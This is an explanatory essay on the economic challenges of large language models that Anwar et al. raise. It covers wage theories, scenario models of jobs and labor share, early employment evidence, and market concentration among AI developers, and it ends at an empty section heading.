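# Economic and social disruption from large language models: the challenge set out by Anwar et al.

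## What the agenda argues, and who disagrees

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, program and carry out work on its own as an agent. Economists mostly expect such systems to raise output, but they disagree about what will happen to the people who do the work now. *The Wall Street Journal* asked 16 economists for forecasts. Chandar, one of the 16, reported in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity. Five forecast a net loss of jobs, eight forecast no change and two forecast a gain, with one economist missing from the count.

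The question entered the technical literature on AI safety in 2024 with *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and more than 40 other researchers in total. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. It lists 18 challenges that researchers would have to overcome before anyone could vouch for the safety of LLMs, and over 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a dissertation. Thirteen of the challenges concern how the models work and how developers build them. The other five are "sociotechnical", and one of these, Section 4.4, is about economics.

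Anwar et al. treat economic disruption as a safety problem because they define safety broadly. They call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and they count how people deploy and use it as part of its safety. Lost wages can fit that definition even when a model does exactly what its developer intended. Economists call this kind of harm a general equilibrium effect, meaning that it reaches people through wages, prices and demand across the economy rather than through their own use of a product. For example, a translator who has never used a chatbot can lose income because her clients use one. Making the chatbot more truthful or polite would not help her, which is why Anwar et al. expect that the remedies may have to be economy-wide policies.

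Section 4.4 has four parts, on the workforce, inequality, education and global economic development, and ends with 15 research questions, numbered 166 to 180. Anwar et al. give no probabilities or dates, and one of their three arguments about pay concerns machines that do not exist yet. This is a little inconsistent with their introduction, where they promise to favor challenges that are not speculative.

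### Three arguments about pay

Since the Industrial Revolution, technology has regularly put some people out of work, and the wealth it created has paid for new jobs elsewhere. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review, shows why automation can raise wages. In one of its models, output requires many different tasks, and more of one task is a poor substitute for another. If machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, each of the others gets twice as much labor. Because those tasks were holding output back, an extra hour of work is now worth more. The result depends on plentiful capital and on some tasks remaining that only people can do.

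Anwar and colleagues see three ways in which LLMs might break this pattern.

The most modest argument is that LLMs may displace workers faster than earlier technologies did. They may also displace highly skilled workers, whom earlier technologies did not, making it harder for society to adjust. This argument goes back at least to Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). They reject the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, but still find two routes to unemployment. Employers may keep wages above the level at which everyone would find work, because workers who feel fairly paid try harder. Or machines may replace jobs faster than the displaced workers can find new ones. On this account, the damage depends heavily on the speed of adoption, and would be small if adoption were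 slow.

The next argument concerns the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other assets. Average pay equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker, so if AI raises output while lowering the labor share, the effect on pay depends on which change is proportionally larger. Anwar and colleagues call this a "horse race". In a hypothetical example, if output triples while the labor share drops from 60 to 30 percent, total pay rises by half. If the share drops to 15 percent, total pay falls by a quarter. As an example of workers who have already lost out in this way, Anwar and colleagues cite the median male blue-collar worker in the United States, whose inflation-adjusted wage fell over four decades in which the economy tripled. They suggest that white-collar workers may be next.

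Theory does not pick the winner of this race. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have a different mix of skills from the natives, some natives lose, but native pay as a whole must rise, since each group can do what it is relatively better at. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills, wages return to where they were once firms have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. Pay can fall when investors shift money out of tools that workers use and into robots that need no workers. In the version that Trammell and Korinek work out, wages then rise only if

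g_B > (α / (1 − α)) × g_A

where g_A is the rate at which robots improve, g_B is the rate at which technology makes workers more productive, and α is the share of income going to equipment in the part of the economy that still employs people. With α at one third, the workers' technology has to improve more than half as fast as the robots do. Nobody knows either rate for the coming decades.

The most radical argument concerns machines that can do virtually all work. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that a machine's cost sets a ceiling on the wage for the same job, because no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. For centuries, workers have responded to such ceilings by moving to jobs that machines could not do. If machines can do everything, workers have no other jobs to move to, and the ceiling keeps falling as machines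 get cheaper. Korinek and Juelfs call labor economically redundant once the machine costs less than keeping a worker alive. If machine costs halve every two years, that will take 2 × log₂(c_m / c_0) years, where c_m is today's cost of replacing one unit of labor in its most expensive use and c_0 is the cost of a worker's subsistence. If c_m is a billion dollars and c_0 is a thousand, that is about 40 years. The estimate depends on the assumed halving time, and would be about 80 years if costs halved every four years.

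Wages could fall below the cost of living even without full automation. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs somebody to press an on-switch every morning. Labor is essential to production in that economy, but almost all of it is worth less than a worker needs to live on.

Anwar and colleagues state this argument with fewer qualifications than its sources do. They write that wages would fall to the machines' "user cost", the cost of owning and running them. In the 2017 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, the outcome depends on what else is scarce. If investors can add equipment freely, human wages may stay where they were even as labor's share of income goes to zero. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, the landowners absorb the gains and real wages fall. The research group Epoch AI uses the same reasoning about scarce inputs to argue that human-level AI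 could push wages below subsistence.

Korinek and Juelfs respond to several obvious objections. One comes from trade theory, which holds that a country that is worse at producing everything still gains by specializing in what it is least bad at. The same might be true of people competing with machines. They reply that trade theory takes the workers as given and does not address whether they would earn enough to stay alive. They are less sure about "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, in which customers want a human for being human. They concede that such jobs could hold wages up if customers can tell the difference, still prefer the human when the machine is better, and have enough income to pay.

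### Work as more than income

In Section 4.4, Anwar and colleagues worry about more than pay. Automation often brings more surveillance, a faster pace and less say over one's own work, and they fear that LLMs will spread these conditions. They also note that many people draw identity and meaning from their jobs, which they would lose along with their income if they were laid off.

Korinek and Juelfs respond that people who value work for its own sake can go on doing it after machines make it unprofitable, provided they have another source of income. Many would rather not, since in surveys most workers are not very satisfied with their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that as machines take over production, society should phase out work, starting with the people who produce least and like their jobs least. Welfare systems that make benefits depend on working do the reverse. However, one person's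 job can also benefit others, for instance through friendships at work or political stability, and these side effects, which economists call externalities, can justify a public policy that encourages work. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested in 2017 that subsidizing jobs might be better than giving people money, unless attitudes to work changed. Five years later, Korinek and Juelfs conjectured that in the long run society would do better to get these benefits in other ways.

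The economist Anton Korinek coauthored all these theoretical papers, and Anwar and colleagues mark him as a major contributor to the agenda. Its economic section cites eight works he wrote or cowrote, so its economics comes largely from one line of research. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia and now also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as Cole (2026) reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Readers may want to keep his position at Anthropic in mind when considering his forecasts, though he had published the core of the theory by 2017. He doesn't claim that the statistics already support him, and told Cole that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet."

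### Steering AI toward helping workers

Anwar and colleagues consider the outcome open, because companies and governments choose which tools to build. They distinguish AI that does a task in place of a worker (automation) from AI that helps a worker do it (augmentation). Their example is a call center, where AI could either take the calls itself or advise human agents on how to handle them.

Anwar et al. ask how developers can design systems that augment workers (168) and how they can assess in advance whether a system will improve working conditions (167). They also ask how business leaders can be taught to benefit from LLMs with little disruption (169), and how developers can keep economic policymakers informed of coming changes (173). They raise the possibility of legally requiring developers to assess effects on working conditions in advance, but doubt that this would work well for a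 technology with so many uses.

Their deeper doubt is that a tool may help workers at first and displace them later. The call-center example shows how easily this could happen, since a system that can tell an agent what to say next already does much of the work of replying to the customer.

The theory behind steering has moved in the same direction. The 2020 version of Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress*, which Anwar and colleagues cite, named intelligent assistants as an example of labor-friendly innovation. The 2026 version finds that steering does more good where social safety nets work badly, and that its benefits grow at first as technology devalues labor. Past a critical threshold the benefits decline, and redistributing income becomes the better policy. Korinek repeated the point to central bankers in a June 2026 Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI*. Trammell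 and Korinek give a reason to doubt that steering can work forever. If wages keep rising while the price of a capable robot stays the same, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than the worker, and this happens sooner if steering succeeds in raising wages.

If this is right, steering delays the disruption. That may matter a lot to someone in the middle of a career, but it does not answer the argument about machines that can do everything.

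### A task is not a job

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, sorts participants in the debate by their answers to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear. It places Korinek and the heads of several AI companies among "the alarmed". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu are among "the patient". David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, is among "the excited", with a qualification. The labels are loose, since Acemoglu was also one of the five economists on the *Wall Street Journal* panel who forecast a net loss of jobs.

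Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) criticize the alarmed view most directly, in *Messy Jobs*. Many forecasts start from exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI can do. But employers hire people for jobs, which are bundles of tasks, and these economists argue that the important factor is how much it costs to separate those tasks.

Their 2026 working paper, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, formalizes this in a model of a job with two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or take it over and leave the other to the worker. If separating the tasks costs little, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over one task and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if customers do not buy much more of the product as its price falls. If separating the tasks costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and the worker still sells the whole service with AI's help and keeps more of the revenue.

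Luis Garicano describes what makes a bundle of tasks strong in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Demand may be unpredictable, so nobody knows beforehand whether a call will be routine. One task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. And when AI drafts and a person signs, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, while banks and regulators want someone to hold responsible. Wu found a case in customer service, the occupation Anwar and colleagues chose for their example. A Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialized model for two years still needed human agents to notice what a caller was not saying, and a manager said that switching back and forth between AI and people would cost too much.

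Garicano's other cases are persuasive up to a point. In 2013 two researchers put the probability that machines would automate accountants and auditors at 94 percent, but the United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show the number growing by 5 percent through 2034. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose bundle is weak, face a projected 6 percent decline. Travel agents fit his argument less well. The weekly earnings of those who remain rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, but the number of agents is more than 60 percent below its peak, and the earnings figures don't cover those who left the occupation.

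Other work on how firms divide labor adds to the doubt. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling tasks can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can run together as a "chain" if they are adjacent. No person has to step in partway through a chain, so it avoids the handovers that made separating tasks expensive at the Chinese firm.

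For Garicano, the last protection for human work is authority. Every project runs into situations that no contract covers, and somebody has to decide what to do and take the blame. An AI agent cannot be sued or fired. He grants that it could in principle gain the standing to be held responsible, but the courts, licenses and registries that give people this standing took centuries to build. Korinek sees many of the same obstacles but disagrees about how long they will last. His keynote lists similar remaining roles for human labor, based on tacit knowledge, trust and law, but classes them as temporary barriers. He counts only a few human-centered roles, including AI oversight, as fundamental.

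Autor's research on new tasks also supports the hopeful side. These are tasks that did not exist before a technology arrived, and they offset some of the work it took over. He and his coauthors found that 63.5 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. In his 2026 lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, Autor asks whether it is enough to think of AI as automating tasks, or whether economists need a richer notion of jobs. Autor, Korinek and the economist Martha Gimbel took opposing sides in the *Journal* in June 2026, under the headline "Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?". Trammell and Korinek accept the historical record but deny that it can reassure anyone indefinitely. They argue that human abilities are finite, and that a machine that has all of them can do the new tasks too. Their logic is hard to fault, but it applies only once such machines exist and are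 cheap enough to use.

### The pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than progress in the models will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who want to keep institutions as they are. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

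This position matters most for the turnover argument. If firms need many years to reorganize around AI, more people can retrain or retire before their jobs disappear. Anwar and colleagues partly agree, since they cite the need to teach white-collar workers to use LLMs as one reason for slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues do not forecast where wages will end up after the reorganization. Their essay also announces a new research organization that plans to study labor disruption, among other subjects, so some of the evidence for their view has yet to be gathered.

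The two sides disagree on three points. The first is how much LLMs will affect work. One side argues that the effect will be limited because jobs bundle tasks together, new tasks appear and organizations change slowly, while the other points to machines that get cheaper every year. The second is who receives the gains, which matters even if jobs survive. Garicano rules out mass unemployment in rich countries able to fund the transition, but allows that labor's share of income may fall. Anwar and colleagues fear a market with only a few AI companies. The third is what happens to skill and knowledge. Anwar and colleagues expect LLMs to devalue expertise that people spent years acquiring. Garicano expects experienced judgment to keep its market value, but concedes that AI is disrupting the junior jobs in which people have acquired it.

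## How far jobs and wages could fall, and what the records show

In question 166, Anwar and colleagues ask how researchers could forecast the effects of LLMs on work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents one way, a model that calculates wages and unemployment up to 2030 from assumptions about AI. The paper describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Anthropic's institute published it in September 2026, and one of the model's inputs comes from records of how people use Claude.

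### From AI's abilities to paychecks

The model has two groups of occupations. Managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff do "cognitive" work and make up 62 percent of employed Americans. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI does not affect directly.

Three inputs determine how much AI adds to production: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people actually use it for those tasks, and how much it helps each time. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by 2030 and people use it 40 percent of the time. The gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 57 percent more output for the same cost. Since labor receives 60 percent of national income, overall productivity rises by roughly

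0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

which means about 3 percent more output from the same workers and equipment. GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because firms also add equipment.

The other three inputs concern disruption: how often AI does a task outright instead of helping a worker, how many new tasks for people appear for each one it takes over, and how easily someone who loses a cognitive job can find work in another occupation. When AI takes over a task, all the wages for that task go to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker. This lowers labor's share of income, but average pay can still rise. If firms could rent all the computers and machines they wanted at today's price, competition would pass the entire productivity gain on to workers, and the average wage in the substantial scenario would be about 5.5 percent higher than it would have been without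 AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is scarcer, with a supply elasticity of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. Owners of capital then keep part of the gain, and the average wage is only about 2 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

Unemployment has two causes in the model. Pay for cognitive work falls slowly, so employers lay people off instead of keeping everyone on for less. Laid-off workers then need time to find other work, because a software engineer, for example, cannot quickly become an electrician.

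The table gives the inputs and results that Korinek and colleagues report for 2030. Without AI, the labor share would be 60 percent and unemployment among cognitive workers 2.9 percent. "Ease of changing occupation" is how effective an hour of job hunting is in the other group of occupations, compared with an hour in one's own, and is normally 0.17.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
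| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **GDP above the no-AI path** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **Labor share** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
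| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The 17.9 percent figure depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year the cognitive wage moves halfway to the level at which everyone would have work, and they concede that economists have no agreed value for this speed. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 2.6 percent, but the cognitive wage would be 42 percent lower than it would be without AI. If pay hardly moved, unemployment would reach 24 percent.

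The modest scenario is close to Daron Acemoglu's view. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites his forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. That is at most 0.7 percent over the decade, which the modest scenario reaches by 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, compared with 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

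The model does not include rapid progress in robotics, so in the extreme scenario people outside the cognitive occupations earn a third more than they would without AI. That gain would be much less certain if machines could also do manual work. The model also leaves out the further job losses that would follow if laid-off workers cut their spending. Both omissions make the extreme scenario look milder than it might be. But the model also leaves out the bundling of tasks that Garicano and colleagues expect to protect many jobs, which may make all three scenarios too harsh.

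### The horse race in numbers

In the extreme scenario, labor's total income is about the same as it would have been without AI. Labor receives a smaller share of income, 45.2 percent instead of 60 percent, but the economy is 32.4 percent larger, and 0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60. Practically all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who receive 81 percent more than they would have without AI.

Total pay in cognitive occupations falls 31 percent, because more than a fifth of the jobs disappear and the rest pay less. Other occupations gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. After that transfer, the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off, but they know of no transfer that large made in response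 to a new technology.

The result also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. With a supply elasticity of 1 instead of 3, the calculation gives 0.412 × 1.213 ≈ 0.50, and workers as a group receive a sixth less than they would have without AI. With the same AI but unlimited capital at today's price, it gives 0.491 × 1.433 ≈ 0.70, about a sixth more than without AI. Korinek and colleagues chose 3 because firms can build computing equipment in a year or two and raise the money worldwide, though they admit that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower figure.

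The economist Alex Tabarrok draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same model in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), arguing that a smaller share of a much larger economy need not leave workers worse off. He extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one would require any net transfer to labor as a whole. He also considers compensation within the workforce easier than Korinek and colleagues suggest, for three reasons. First, much of the adjustment can happen as older accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead, without anyone changing careers. Second, governments can tax consumption instead of wages, which shifts part of the burden onto owners of capital. Third, governments have funded large payments quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain once paid slaveowners about 5 percent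 of GDP in compensation for abolition.

These arguments account for only part of the gap by 2030. Tabarrok concedes that retirement and career choice will do little by then. He estimates that shifting taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would give workers net relief of 2.75 percent of GDP, less than a third of the 9 percent that cognitive workers would need. Some of that relief would go to electricians and cooks, whose pay has already risen. Neither of his precedents reached 9 percent of GDP, and Britain made its payment only once, to property owners.

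His central claim holds for the main version of the extreme scenario but fails when capital is slow to expand. Compensation looks hardest in a case that Korinek and colleagues put in a footnote, where AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, creates no new tasks for them, and capital expands slowly. GDP is 7.2 percent above its no-AI path, while total labor income falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Restoring the cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, which is affordable on paper but would leave very little of the gain for anyone else. Compensation is easiest to fund when AI does the work far better than people did, because what economists call "so-so" automation, which replaces workers while improving little on their work, produces much less gain to share.

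The historical record supports Tabarrok, at least for average pay. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) fitted a standard model of production to data from the United States and 11 other industrialized countries. They estimate that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, because it accompanied a larger rise in output. The estimate assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too if labor's share falls because firms gain market power. Many people can also lose while the average rises, as the median male blue-collar worker did. The US labor share fell by only about 0.1 percent a year over that period, whereas in the extreme scenario it loses a quarter of its value by 2030.

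### What has happened to jobs so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no widespread job losses from AI in the United States. They used records through June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment in their sample grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the one-fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

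Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and it is widest in occupations where people have Claude do tasks outright. Base pay has barely changed.

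Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. When they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The drop is hard to interpret because AI may be replacing the kind of formal knowledge that colleges teach.

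Timing also complicates the evidence, because exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and some of their later decline only reversed that boom. They have lost 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since mid-2020, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those to the reversal. The other 17 came after late 2022, when exposed occupations had already returned to their pre-pandemic position.

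The size of the gap also depends on the data and the method. Estimates that compare workers within the same firm shifted noticeably when the researchers improved their data processing. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample, which leans toward large firms, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which was not distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. The 19 percent is a poor guide to the whole economy, though a gap seems to have opened in white-collar industries.

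Remote work is the main rival explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming favors it because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. In the ADP data, however, 15 of the 18 points remain after accounting for remote work, and exposed young workers also fall behind in jobs that can't be done from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who analyzed those data, acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler found a much larger role for remote work using online professional profiles and job postings.

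Danish data allow a more direct test because they identify the workplaces that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they can rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Denmark has the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers more than others did.

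This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the gap, but the records stop in December 2024, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. Also, if every firm hires fewer juniors because it expects AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters won't reveal the effect. The Danish study does support the argument about new tasks. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new kinds of work, such as checking what the AI produced, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

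The French evidence is less detailed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers but concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect. It adds that some firms cite AI to justify layoffs they are making for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

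### Why unemployment has stayed flat

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, which would be expected if AI were shutting young people out of work. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group in June, July and August was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase over earlier summers or relative to the other groups.

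This is compatible with the payroll gap, because the two studies measure different things. If nobody hires a graduate as a programmer, there is one fewer job in an exposed occupation, but she is not unemployed if she takes a job in a less exposed one. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent. She may also find work at a small firm outside the sample, or go back to university, in which case Fairlie and Wu no longer count her. Their comparison with the previous four years is also better at detecting a sudden jump than a gap that has widened slowly since 2022. She may still be worse off than she would have been, because the unemployment rate doesn't measure job quality.

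Unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. In *Class of 2026*, the think tank EPI infers that AI is probably not the cause, since graduates are more exposed to it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has also fallen in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, which weakens the inference.

Flat unemployment does not favor the modest scenario over the others, either. All three start from the same estimate for mid-2026, in which AI can affect 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work. That means AI would be doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work, too little to move national statistics much in any scenario. Up to that point, the three scenarios differ by a few tenths of a percent of GDP, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues conclude that nobody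 can yet rule out any of them. The gap among young workers cannot show which scenario is right, because the model has no age groups and treats a new graduate and a manager with 20 years' experience as the same kind of cognitive worker.

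## Who receives the gains: AI companies, users and poorer countries

In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe for 2030, almost all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Those owners could be millions of people with pension savings, or the shareholders of two or three AI companies. Anwar and colleagues fear that a few companies will take the gains, because they expect the market for the best models to tend toward natural monopoly, where costs are lowest when one firm serves everyone. Training a leading model has a high upfront cost, and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, would favor the company that is ahead. The winner could charge high prices and then enter the industries that buy its models, such as law and medicine. If the models became good at everything, their market could be the entire economy.

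### How the market could tip toward one seller

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, set out the mechanism in more detail. They cite an estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) from GPT-4o, probably close to its own cost. If training costs F and each answer costs c, a firm that sells q answers has an average cost of

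F / q + c

which falls as the firm grows. Two firms that divide the market between them have to pay F twice.

The same arithmetic limits how many firms can survive. If customers together pay R more than it costs to run the models, at most R / F firms can recover the training cost F. Spending on computing for the leading models roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If F kept tripling while R doubled, the number of viable firms would fall by a third each year. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

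Korinek and Vipra see a much smaller role for network effects than the agenda does, although Korinek worked on both papers. One ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Data from users can improve a model, but it is not the main source of improvement, and a firm that is behind may gain more from extra data than the leader does. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback effect that social networks never had. A lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead could keep growing unless further progress becomes harder too quickly.

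Markets for digital platforms often began with many entrants and years of losses, until most firms gave up and the survivors raised their profits. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such prices benefit customers, but they contribute nothing to the cost of training, so they can last only as long as investors keep paying for it.

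### Where the profits are

Anwar and colleagues ask in question 170 how likely a monopoly or oligopoly is. The top of the market already looks like an oligopoly. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. Far more developers compete in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

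Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, though its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. The early performance gap was much wider. On a composite of four benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

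A company with the best model can't charge as much when a rival's model is nearly as good. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September scored three points below the best closed model on one index, at 60 percent of the price. Some customers will still pay for the best model, as Interconnects' writer does, because new closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

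Anthropic's accounts show little sign of monopoly profit so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, and a monopolist would have had less reason to offer them.

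By contrast, Nvidia, which sells the chips, made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of about $130 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, or 56 cents per dollar of sales. An analysts' report that Korinek and Vipra cite put its share of the market for data center graphics processors at 98 percent in early 2024. The profit may not last, since some of it may reflect a temporary shortage, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft are designing their own chips. For now, though, the agenda's concern about the market power of model developers applies more to Nvidia than to the developers themselves.

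Losses and price cuts are also common in the early years of a platform market, so they do not refute the forecast. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion of that is due in the next 12 months (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). Few newcomers could raise such sums, but the commitments also pressure Anthropic to keep finding customers. Price rises after competitors leave, without a matching rise in costs, would be stronger evidence of monopoly.

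### Antitrust and open models

Anwar and colleagues suggest two remedies, a firm antitrust response and wider access through open models.

Korinek and Vipra favor giving antitrust authorities stronger powers to stop acquisitions in advance, because a buyer can absorb a startup's trade secrets before anyone undoes the deal. But companies can get around merger rules. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection and paid it $650 million for a license, without formally buying it. A more basic difficulty is that if the market is a natural monopoly, keeping several firms in business means paying for the same training several times. Governments could instead regulate a dominant developer somewhat like an electricity company, for example by requiring it to charge similar customers the same price.

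Open models avoid that duplication, since copying a trained model costs almost nothing. The main objection is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety might have to take priority over competition if the risks became severe, and add that competition can also lead developers to neglect safety research.

Someone also has to pay to train open models. Meta could give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising, but a company that sells only models cannot do the same. Open models are also usually only partly open. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data as the standard definition of open source requires, so outsiders can run and adapt these models but would struggle to rebuild them. Anyone who runs an open model still needs chips, so open releases do not reduce Nvidia's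 profits.

### Many sellers, similar mistakes

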